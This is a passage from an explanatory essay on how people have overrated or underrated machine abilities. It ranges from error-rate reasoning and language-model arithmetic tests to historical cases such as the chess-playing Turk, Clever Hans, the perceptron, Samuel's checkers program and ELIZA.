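# False alarms and false dismissals of machine intelligence, and what they say about judging new claims

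## Two ways to misjudge a machine

A capability claim is a statement that a machine can do a certain kind of task, such as playing chess, recognising a face or adding long numbers. People made and disputed such claims long before computers existed. The Turk, a chess-playing automaton built in 1770, had a human player hidden inside. People can misjudge a machine in two ways. In a *false alarm*, they credit it with an ability it lacks. In a *false dismissal*, they deny an ability it has, or explain it away as a trick. Psychologists who study animals have been making both mistakes for more than a century, and much of the vocabulary for discussing the machine cases comes from them.

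| | The machine has the ability | The machine lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| **People credit it** | Correct credit | False alarm |
| **People deny it** | False dismissal | Correct denial |

The four boxes simplify real judgements. People believe things by degrees, and whether a machine "has" an ability can depend on the wording of the task. But the boxes are enough to expose a confusion about error rates.

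### Two pairs of error rates

There are two ways to measure how often people misjudge machines. One starts from the machines' actual abilities and measures the share of absent abilities that people credit and the share of present abilities that they deny. The other starts from people's verdicts and measures the share of credited abilities that are absent and the share of denied abilities that are present. It is easy to quote one of these four rates as if it were another.

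A hypothetical set of 100 claims shows how much the answers can differ. The claimed ability is present in 20 cases and absent in 80. The judges err at the same rate in both directions, crediting the ability in one-fifth of the cases where it is absent and denying it in one-fifth of the cases where it is present.

| | Present | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credited** | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| **Denied** | 4 | 64 | 68 |
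| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The columns show that the judges are wrong about 20% of the abilities that are present and 20% of those that are absent. The rows show that half of the abilities they credit (16 of 32) are absent, while only about 6% of those they deny (4 of 68) are present. When these judges announce a new ability, they are therefore as likely to be wrong as right, even though they are no more credulous than dismissive. If 80 abilities were present and 20 absent, the same judges would be right in 94% of their announcements and wrong in half of their denials. The only difference between the two cases is the *base rate*, which is the share of all claims of that kind that are true.

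So the complaint that sceptics are too harsh concerns the columns, but a reader judging a new press release needs the rows. It is harder to tell whether historical cases can supply either, because a collection of famous blunders leaves out most of the correct verdicts.

### What "is it real?" can mean

When a machine does something surprising, people usually ask "is it real?", which combines three questions. Did the behaviour occur as reported? What produced it? Does it carry over to other tasks?

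Did the behaviour occur, and what produced it? These are separate questions. The first is factual, and answering it means checking whether the machine made those moves unaided and whether somebody picked the best of forty attempts. The second is about the cause. In the 1900s, the horse Clever Hans did give correct answers to sums, but he was picking up unconscious human cues. Such cues are one kind of *artifact*, a feature of the test, the data or the staging that produces good results without the ability.

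Intuitions from human life mislead us most when we assume that skill at one task carries over to others. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that a person who manages one cognitively sophisticated task can very likely manage many others, but that the same inference fails for machines. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, by the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), gives the example of systems that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail to add up a row of seven ones.

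In many disputes about AI, each side is answering a different one of these questions. Some people on both sides also skip a question. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors about language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting the next piece of it. Some people take fluent, creative output as evidence of human-like understanding, so they judge what produced the behaviour from the behaviour alone. Others take next-word prediction as proof that the system has no access to meaning at all. They are using a description of the mechanism to decide what the system can do, which has to be tested.

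### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists commonly distinguish *competence*, what a system knows or is able to do, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without using "knowing", a loaded word to use about a computer. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Psychologists allow for both possibilities when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf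 observe that researchers testing language models apply the distinction almost exclusively to good results. These researchers question whether a success shows competence, but take a failure as evidence that the model lacks it.

The obvious worry is that this reasoning could excuse any machine's failure, since one can always say that the machine would have succeeded under kinder conditions. Firestone's two examples from psychology are useful here because they had different outcomes. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall. Psychologists suspected that clumsy hands were to blame, so they used puppet shows instead, and infants stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects resting on a surface. The infants had expected unsupported objects to fall all along. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal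 tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax. In both cases, researchers identified a suspected obstacle, removed it and tested again. An excuse for a machine should be judged the same way, and it is weak if nobody can say what the obstacle is.

### Dogs and digits

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) propose that people who test AI borrow the habits of animal psychology, which had to learn to guard against both errors. Their example of a false dismissal concerns dogs and *object permanence*, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. In the hard version of the test, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog that the container is empty.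 Dogs do not reliably find the reward. According to the paper, early studies concluded that dogs lacked object permanence, but later work found that the container had distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward.

Research on dogs may have produced a false alarm and then a false dismissal, using nearly the same task. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) reports that early experiments credited dogs with the top level of performance on Jean Piaget's developmental scale for infants. Most experimenters later concluded that dogs were solving the hidden-movement task by learned associations, not by keeping the vanished object in mind. A further study then found that a moving container hurt dogs' performance even when the dogs could see where the reward went. This result weakens the evidence that dogs lack the ability, but it does not show that they have it. *Now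 You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) defends the claim that dogs have it, drawing on several kinds of test, and the dispute continues.

Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example for machines. Software cuts text into chunks called tokens, and a language model handles each token as a single symbol, so it does not receive a number as a row of digits. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the software split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0. Addition lines numbers up from the right, so the chunks of the answer could be misaligned with the chunks of the numbers being added.

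Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, removed the obstacle by writing the numbers with commas, which forces the tokenizer to split 8,302,080 into 8, 302 and 080. On sums of two numbers with seven to nine digits each, GPT-3.5 went from 75.6% correct to 97.8%, and GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as the # sign, worked about as well, which suggests that the gain did not come merely from commas making numbers look more familiar. The same number of separators in the wrong places did not help, which suggests that it did not come from extra computation on the added symbols either. Without commas, when the answer had more digits than either input, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. Whenever it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the fourth digit, where the second token begins, was wrong. That looks much more like a procedure failing at a fixed point than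 like guesswork.

So the excuse holds for those models and those sums, but it does not cover everything. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models, most of them from 2025, add pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long. The accuracy of every model working without code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. Many errors were misalignments that do trace back to tokens. GPT-5, for example, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Another large group were carrying mistakes in columns that summed to exactly 9 or 10, and these behaved like independent random slips. If a model slips with probability *p* at each such column and a sum has *n* of them, it gets the sum right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a slip rate of 1% and twenty such columns, it gets nearly one sum in five wrong.

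A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could write and run short programs avoided most of these errors. Whether it can add depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its tools. *Elicitation* is the general term for the prompts, tools and time that testers give a system to bring out what it can do. Time matters as much as tools. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models did very poorly at multiplication and division when they answered with little or no intermediate reasoning. Models with room for long reasoning did much better, using 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. "Language models can't do arithmetic" can therefore be true or false, depending on the tools and room for reasoning a model is given.

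### Standards that people would fail

There are reasons to expect people both to overestimate and to underestimate machine intelligence, and the two errors do not obviously cancel out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews why people see minds where there may be none. Viewers of a classic animation described triangles and circles as chasing and fearing one another. On one evolutionary account, mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator is far less harmful than missing a real one, so natural selection favoured over-detection. Scientists know about this tendency and guard against it, and Millière and Rathkopf suspect that this caution has produced the opposite error.

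Millière and Rathkopf call that fault *anthropocentric bias*, roughly the habit of judging models by human standards without justifying them. In one form, people assume that a failure always means a missing ability, as they might have with the sums. In another, they discount a success because the machine did not reach it the way a human would. Their own example is again addition. A giant table of memorised sums would not amount to competence, since it is useless for any sum not in the table, but a general method would, even if it differed from the human one. On this view, competence depends on whether the method generalises, not on whether it resembles human thought. That seems right for claims about capability, though someone who wants a model of the human mind has good reason to care about resemblance too.

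Unequal test conditions are the easiest form of the bias to fix. Millière and Rathkopf recount a comparison in which people beat language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested clauses. The people had been given instructions, training and feedback, and the models had been given none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner lists older cases from primate research, where experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers.

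Buckner calls the underlying mistake *anthropofabulation*, which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of what humans do. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that in the study of grammar, this could mean demanding near-perfect accuracy from a network while excusing human slips as performance errors. Actual human scores are less impressive and less stable than the phrase "human level" implies. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on abstract visual puzzles, cautions that its averages describe a typical paid online worker at a given rate of pay, and that different pay, time pressure or recruitment might change them.

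Buckner is also wary of the words "real" and "genuine", because a critic who says that a machine does not *really* learn can tighten the definition each time the machine passes a test. Some critics of neural networks counted learning as "real" only if the learner could formally justify the result, which would mean that children do not really learn to walk. The complaint about moving goalposts is fair up to a point, but a harder test is needed if the machine passed the old one through an artifact. One useful check is whether ordinary people would pass the new test.

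### One machine and its successors

The right verdict can also change within a year as new systems appear. A *premature claim* is false of the system it was made about but true of a later one, while an *overtaken doubt* is right about the system tested but wrong about its successors.

Firestone's article shows how a doubt of this sort can form. Researchers had trained nine image-recognition networks to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine scored at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considered possible explanations, such as eyesight, answer options and a task slanted towards humans, found none that fitted, and judged the difference deep for "these machine-learning implementations". The original researchers had gone further and described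 a fundamental inability in feedforward networks, in which signals run one way with no feedback loops. A year later, *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reported that feedback might not be necessary for such visual reasoning. The finding about the nine networks stands, but it was weak support for a conclusion about a whole class of machines.

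Careful authors say what their tests did not cover. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) states that its tests left out higher-effort reasoning settings and newer models, and that other prompts might have produced better results. People tend to drop such qualifications when they repeat a finding as "AI can't reason". This makes old predictions hard to score, because "computers cannot do this" might have been about one existing program or about every program anyone will ever write. A later success refutes only the broader claim, and the people who said it often did not specify which they meant.

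## The chess-playing Turk and Clever Hans, 1770–1907

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the chess-playing Turk had a man inside it. He also argued that no machine could play chess, which was false. Nearly seventy years later, when the horse Clever Hans was famous in Berlin, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst learned much more from experiments than Poe had from argument.

### Inside the chest

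Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, built the Turk for the Austrian empress Maria Theresa and first showed it in 1770. Johann Nepomuk Maelzel, an inventor and showman, bought it after Kempelen died in 1804 and took it to the United States in 1826. A figure in Turkish dress sat behind a chest three and a half feet long, two feet wide and two and a half feet high, with a chessboard on top. Before a game, the exhibitor unlocked the doors of the chest in turn and held a candle behind them. Most spectators believed they had seen the whole inside at once and that it held only machinery.

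An adult chess player was hidden inside the Turk's chest throughout the show. *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (Evans, 1939) reprints a detailed description from 1857, with corrections by George Allen, a professor who had known Maelzel. The player sat on a low seat that slid along greased rails. While the exhibitor shone a candle through the smaller compartment, which held dummy machinery made of thin brass, the player sat behind the closed doors of the larger one. The exhibitor then shut the smaller compartment's rear door, walked round to the front and pulled out a long drawer. In those few seconds, the player slid across behind the brasswork, so the exhibitor could open the larger compartment and show it empty. The player's legs went behind the drawer, which looked as deep as the chest but filled only about half that depth when shut.

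Once the exhibitor had closed everything, the player swung the partitions aside and worked by candlelight at a small pegged board of his own. The opponent's chessmen contained magnets, and an iron disc hung beneath each square of the board above the player's head. When a piece was moved, the disc under its old square dropped and swung, then the disc under its new square jumped up. The player copied the move, chose a reply and steered the Turk's left arm with a pantograph, a set of jointed rods that reproduces a movement elsewhere. He also set some noisy wheels turning to imitate the sound of clockwork.

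Library of America (2018) puts the deception at nearly eighty years, but some people discovered the trick much sooner. Joseph von Racknitz of Dresden worked out how the magnets were used in 1789, though not how the player hid. In May 1827 two boys on a shed roof in Baltimore watched Maelzel lift the top off the chest and saw his assistant, William Schlumberger, climb out in his shirtsleeves. The *Baltimore Gazette* ran the story, and a Washington newspaper dismissed it as a publicity stunt by Maelzel. A former operator revealed the secret to a Paris magazine in 1834, yet Maelzel kept touring with the Turk until his death in 1838.

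Maelzel's reputation helped protect the secret. Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant who saw the show that same May, doubted that the Turk played unaided, but he thought Maelzel was working it with concealed keys. He wrote in his diary that hiding a man in the chest would be "a contemptible trick", and he didn't suspect Maelzel of it because his mechanical trumpeter and rope-dancers were so beautiful. Gilmor later changed his mind.

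### Poe's seventeen observations

Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and published "Maelzel's Chess-Player" in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836. The essay, reprinted in Pollin's *April 1836 (Texts)* (1997), begins with an argument from first principles and ends with seventeen numbered observations. In *April 1836 (Notes)* (1997), Pollin shows that Poe took most of his case from a book by the physicist David Brewster, though a few of the observations seem to be his own.

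Poe argued from first principles by comparing chess with arithmetic. He readily believed in the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the last, and the opponent's free choices would upset any sequence that a machine had begun. He thought this proved mathematically that a mind directed the Turk. But his argument rules out only a machine that plays a fixed list of moves, as a music box plays a tune. A machine could instead follow a rule for answering each position as it arises, taking the opponent's choices as new data.

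The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a chess-playing machine in 1912 and showed it in Paris in 1914, according to Google Arts & Culture's *The Chess Player*. The machine played only the endgame of king and rook against a lone king. The IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo*, which dates the machine to 1911, describes how it sensed the pieces electrically and moved its own with a mechanical arm, without human help. It also quotes a 1915 *Scientific American* report of his view that "the limits within which thought is really necessary need to be better defined". Poe had put that limit in the wrong place, as did Evans, who was still calling a chess-playing machine impossible in 1939.

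Poe's third observation was that the Turk sometimes lost, whereas a pure machine "would always win". He reasoned that once an inventor had found the principle for making a machine play chess, extending it to win one game, and then every game, would be no harder. He was wrong, because a machine that plays by good but imperfect rules will lose to a better player. The Turk's defeats did have human causes. Evans repeats reports that Schlumberger had orders to let ladies win and sometimes played after too much wine. But a spectator could not have distinguished those defeats from a mediocre machine's.

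Torres Quevedo's machine would have passed Poe's test because, as Google's *Celebrating Leonardo Torres-Quevedo, Spanish inventor of the world's first computer game* explains, it always started from a position in which it could not lose. The early computers that played whole games would have failed the test. No result could have persuaded Poe that the Turk was a real chess machine, since he would have taken a loss as proof that there was a man inside and drawn the same conclusion from a win, using his argument from first principles.

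Poe's second observation was much better. The opponent sat at a separate table, and Maelzel walked back and forth copying each move from one board to the other. Poe noticed that the cloth at the Turk's left shoulder stirred about two seconds before the arm moved. After Maelzel copied a move, the opponent could therefore wait for the stir and take the move back while Maelzel's back was turned. Poe reported that when this happened, the arm stayed still. If so, information about the withdrawal had reached the Turk without passing through Maelzel or the board in front of it, and in 1836 a watching human was by far the most likely explanation.

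That would be strong evidence of a human mind, but it may not have happened as Poe described. Pollin points out that Poe wrongly believed the hidden player could see the opponent's table. The real player watched discs under the Turk's own board, which would not have shown the withdrawal until Maelzel copied it.

Several of the other observations fit a hidden man much better than clockwork, and they do not rest on any theory of what machines cannot do. The winding key did not sound attached to a spring or a weight. The Turk rolled its eyes and shook its head only in easy positions, when a player inside would have had attention to spare. The machinery at the back of the small compartment wobbled when Maelzel moved the chest, as if it was built to slide. Maelzel varied the order in which he opened the doors, but never in a way that would have exposed a man moving about as Poe supposed. Nobody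 saw Schlumberger during a game, and the Richmond shows stopped when he fell ill.

Poe also noted that the figure was larger than life, the chest had room for a man, its cloth lining would muffle him, and the opponent sat too far away to hear him breathe. These details show only that a man could have been inside. The irregular timing of the Turk's moves proves little, since any machine that waits for its opponent will move irregularly. Maelzel's refusal to say whether the Turk was a pure machine was suspicious, but a showman might keep quiet for other reasons. The figure's stiffness, which Poe thought deliberate, is also weak evidence.

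He was wrong about some of the rest. No exposé from the period mentions the mirrors he thought he saw inside the figure. He thought the six candles on the chest provided light for a man to see out through the Turk's gauze-covered breast, but they were there to hide the smell of the candle inside. He attributed the Turk's left-handed play to the posture of a man who had climbed up into the figure, but the player never left the chest.

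### Clever Hans and the commission

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent about four years teaching his horse Hans in Berlin. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. He seemed to add fractions, tell the time, spell words using a numbered table of letters and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Von Osten charged nothing for the daily shows in his courtyard and let other people question the horse. In July 1904 the explorer Carl Georg Schillings arrived as a sceptic, but he was convinced after questioning Hans himself and getting correct answers. Hans could answer correctly with von Osten away, and Schillings was unlikely to be an accomplice in a trick.

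In September a commission of thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager named Busch, examined the horse for deliberate signalling and found none. In his introduction to Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), which tells the story in full, Stumpf complains that many people took the commission's report to mean that Hans could think. As far as anyone could tell afterwards, the commission was right that there was no fraud. But honest people can give signals without knowing it, and the commission had ruled out only the kinds of signal that trainers already used.

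Stumpf thought the explanation might be some kind of faint whisper. He admits he did not expect to find movements, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a sharp-eyed circus manager had missed. Though an expert, he underestimated the horse's eyesight at a time when much of Berlin wrongly believed it could do arithmetic.

### Withholding the answer

Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the decisive experiments in October and November 1904. If Hans could read and calculate, he should answer correctly even when the questioner did not know the answer. To test reading, the experimenters showed Hans cards with numerals that nobody else present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had heard both.

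| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading numerals** | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| **Finding a written word** | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| **Adding two numbers** | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| **Counting balls** | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that nobody could blame the failures on tiredness or a strange situation. Von Osten also blamed failures on the questioner, saying that Hans could sense his ignorance and lost respect for him. One of the spelling tests makes that hard to believe. Pfungst knew the positions of only two letters in the table, *a* and *s*, when he asked Hans to spell "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans". The horse got those two letters right and all the others wrong, whereas a loss of respect would probably have affected every letter. Hans also named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper,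 who was present, knew the answers to those four.

Hans was evidently getting information from the people around him, and Pfungst next tested which sense he used, beginning with sight. He put large blinders on the horse and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear him but not see him. In the 35 trials in which the questioner was certainly out of sight, 6% of the answers were right. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner. When Hans wore the same blinders but could see the questioner, 89% of his answers were right over 56 trials, so discomfort from the blinders did not explain the wrong answers.

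An earlier version of this test, with smaller blinders, was easy to misinterpret. Hans strained to see round the edges, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded. The horse was right in 72% of those doubtful trials, compared with 24% of the 25 in which he clearly could not see. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as if Hans had been unable to see, which gave a success rate of just over half and made it seem that Hans did not need to see anyone.

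### Any answer on demand

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little and Hans stopped. Pfungst put the horse's reaction time at about 0.3 seconds. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movements without knowing it. People naturally bend to watch the hoof, and they relax when the taps reach the number they expect.

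Some people objected that the questioner might be reacting to the horse instead, so two observers timed the man and the horse with separate stopwatches. The man's jerk nearly always came first with Schillings and Pfungst. The results were much less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. His jerk came first in more than half of the trials in only three of six series.

Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. He ran 26 such tests, with similar results. Hans would even start tapping without being asked a question whenever Pfungst stooped to write a note.

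Pfungst could also reproduce the details that had made Hans look thoughtful. Hans tapped faster the further a questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further for large numbers. Admirers had noticed the faster tapping, which made it seem that the horse knew he had a long way to go. When Pfungst leaned further halfway through a count of 20, the second ten taps came faster in 31 of 34 trials. If the jerk that stopped him came slightly late, Hans gave one tap too many, which looked like an ordinary slip in counting.

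Pfungst concluded that Hans could not read, count or calculate. His results are overwhelming evidence of how Hans got his answers, but weaker evidence of what a horse could learn. Hans had been rewarded for years with bread and carrots for correct taps, and watching people was an easier way to get them than doing arithmetic.

Many sceptics had rightly denied that Hans could do arithmetic but misidentified the signal he was responding to. They blamed von Osten's hat, his long coat or the hand he put in his carrot pocket, and most accused him of fraud. Pfungst found that hand movements had no effect. Stumpf reported the results on 9 December 1904, less than five months after Schillings first visited the courtyard. Von Osten forbade any more experiments and went on showing the horse. Spectators who had heard about the head movements came to look for them, and regularly left saying they could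 not see any.

### Searching and withholding

One way to test a doubtful machine is to search for a hidden operator. Finding one can settle the matter at once, as it should have when the boys in Baltimore saw Schlumberger climb out. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because people search only where they think to look and when the exhibitor lets them. Maelzel's audiences inspected each compartment, but not all of them at once. The September commission looked hard for deliberate signals and missed the accidental ones. Still, a search is often the natural choice when the suspected trick is a hidden person, as with modern firms that have passed off human workers as software.

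Pfungst removed information that the horse should not have needed. If Hans could add, he should have been able to do so even when the questioner did not know the sum. This kind of test can expose a trick that nobody has guessed. It works whether the help comes from a cheat, an honest teacher or a stray cue in a photograph, which is why researchers have compared some image classifiers to Clever Hans. The tester has to know what the task requires and check that the change has not created a new obstacle, as Pfungst did when he let Hans see the questioner again with the blinders still on.

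Someone could have tried this on the Turk by asking Maelzel to give a show while Schlumberger sat in the audience. Schlumberger's illness in Richmond was close to such a test, and the Turk failed it. But Maelzel could have passed the test by hiring a second chess player, whereas no helper could have given Hans the sum of two numbers when nobody knew both.

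## The perceptron, checkers, ELIZA and PARRY, 1958–1973

The computers of the 1950s and 1960s had no hidden human operators, and anyone with access to a program could read how it worked. People still misjudged machines. They overrated and then underrated an early neural network, mistook one win at checkers for mastery of the game, and attributed understanding to programs that rearranged words or picked stock phrases.

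### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, invented the perceptron, an early neural network made of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. In July 1958 he and the US Navy, which funded him, demonstrated it to reporters as a program on an IBM computer. After about fifty trials, it learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

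The simplest perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if not. With two inputs, it outputs 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *θ*. The learning rule changes the weights and threshold only when the output is wrong. If the output should have been 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If it should have been 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and raises the threshold by 1.

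Suppose the perceptron has to learn "or", which means outputting 1 when at least one input is 1. The weights and the threshold start at 0. For (0, 1), it wrongly outputs 0, so *w*₂ rises to 1 and *θ* drops to −1. For (0, 0), it then wrongly outputs 1, so *θ* goes back to 0. Similar corrections for (1, 0) and (0, 0) leave both weights at 1 and the threshold at 0, and every answer is then right. Rosenblatt and others proved that if any weights can do a task, this rule will find weights that work after a finite number of mistakes.

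For some tasks, no such weights exist. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what a perceptron cannot compute. The best-known example is "exclusive-or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Inputs | Right output | What the weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| (1, 0) | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| (0, 1) | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
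| (1, 1) | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Together, the two middle rows require *w*₁ + *w*₂ to be more than 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, the sum must also be more than *θ*. This contradicts the last row, so no amount of training can produce weights that satisfy every row.

Rosenblatt's machines were a little more complicated, with fixed detectors between the image and the trained weights. A detector wired to both inputs would make exclusive-or possible. But Minsky and Papert also proved that a machine can tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector is wired to every point in the picture. Exclusive-or is the two-point version of that problem.

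A second trained layer removes the difficulty. One unit computes "or", another computes "and", and the output unit fires when the "or" unit is on and the "and" unit is off. Researchers had known since the 1940s that layered networks could compute any logical function, but in 1969 they lacked a good way to train one. The perceptron rule compares a unit's output with the right answer, and the right answer for a unit in the middle is unknown.

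In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. Many people took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general, and for years few researchers worked on them. Historians disagree about how much of the decline the book caused, since funding had begun moving to other kinds of AI before it appeared.

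In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called backpropagation, which others had described earlier. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the final error. The method then works backwards from the output, using calculus to find each weight's share of the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or. Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find weights that work, but it often does.

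The perceptron therefore prompted a false alarm and then a false dismissal. The *Times* article also predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech. Neural networks now do both, but anyone who credited the 1958 machine with these abilities was decades early. The 1969 theorems are still true, but it was a mistake to extend them from networks with one trained layer to every possible network, much as Poe had generalised from a fixed list of moves to every possible chess machine. No widely known result corrected this mistake for seventeen years.

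### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM began writing a checkers program in the 1950s. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach with a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces on each side. It chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent replied well. The program learned by comparing its initial score for a position with the score it got from searching ahead, and adjusting the weights to bring the two closer.

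In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. IBM's *Research News* described him as a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a different account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. According to Schaeffer, Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it. Nealey had not played in any major tournaments, and apparently owed his reputation to beating local players.

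Schaeffer also had Chinook analyse the game. It was heading for a draw until move 16, when Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row and gave the program a king for nothing. Nine moves later the program made a terrible blunder, which was praised in Samuel's published notes as a master stroke. Nealey could then have drawn, but he blundered again. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep". Schaeffer says he was the first to point out the program's blunder in print, some thirty years later.

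Newspapers reported that a computer had beaten a master, and many people came to believe that checkers was solved, meaning that a computer could play it perfectly. Samuel claimed neither. Better evidence came the following year, when Nealey won one game and drew the other five in a six-game rematch by post. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight.

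These results did little to correct the belief. In 1979 *Omni* magazine said that computers had become unbeatable at checkers several years earlier. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of Canada's main science funding agency why it had rejected his application to study the game. The official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" A false alarm can therefore drive researchers away as effectively as a false dismissal. Most games researchers had turned to chess, where Herbert Simon had predicted a machine champion and Hubert Dreyfus had derided the programs.

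Schaeffer's team started work on Chinook in 1989. Its strongest human opponent was Marion Tinsley, who lost only five games between 1950 and 1992. Tinsley won their 1992 title match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch he withdrew after six draws, citing his health, and Chinook took the title. That result did not show that Chinook was the better player, though it defended the title in two more matches. In 2007 Schaeffer's team solved checkers by proving that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw, 45 years after the premature claim that a computer had solved the game.

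### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. The program holds a typed conversation by following a script, a list of keywords with rules attached to each. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, uses the sentence "It seems that you hate me" as a worked example.

Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA scans for keywords and finds "you". It then tries the decomposition rules stored under that word, which are templates for splitting a sentence into parts. The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, splits this sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), puts the third part into a stock sentence, and ELIZA types "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way whatever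 the third part is, so "It seems that you carburettor me" would produce "What makes you think I carburettor you".

When a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the user's boyfriend having made the user come there. ELIZA had only a stored phrase to use, though its question looks like a therapist's insight. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, points out that every other reply in the conversation depends only on the previous sentence. Readers supply the rest of the continuity themselves.

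He chose a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats.

Weizenbaum's most famous observation about ELIZA concerns his secretary, who had long watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as evidence of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. But this was one person's reaction, and she could have wanted privacy without thinking the program understood her, just as people want privacy when they write in a diary.

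In his 1966 article, Weizenbaum made the stronger claim that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no figures. He had told first-time users of DOCTOR to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of that role, so some of what looked like credulity may have been people following his instructions. When users did step out of the role, the quality of the replies quickly fell.

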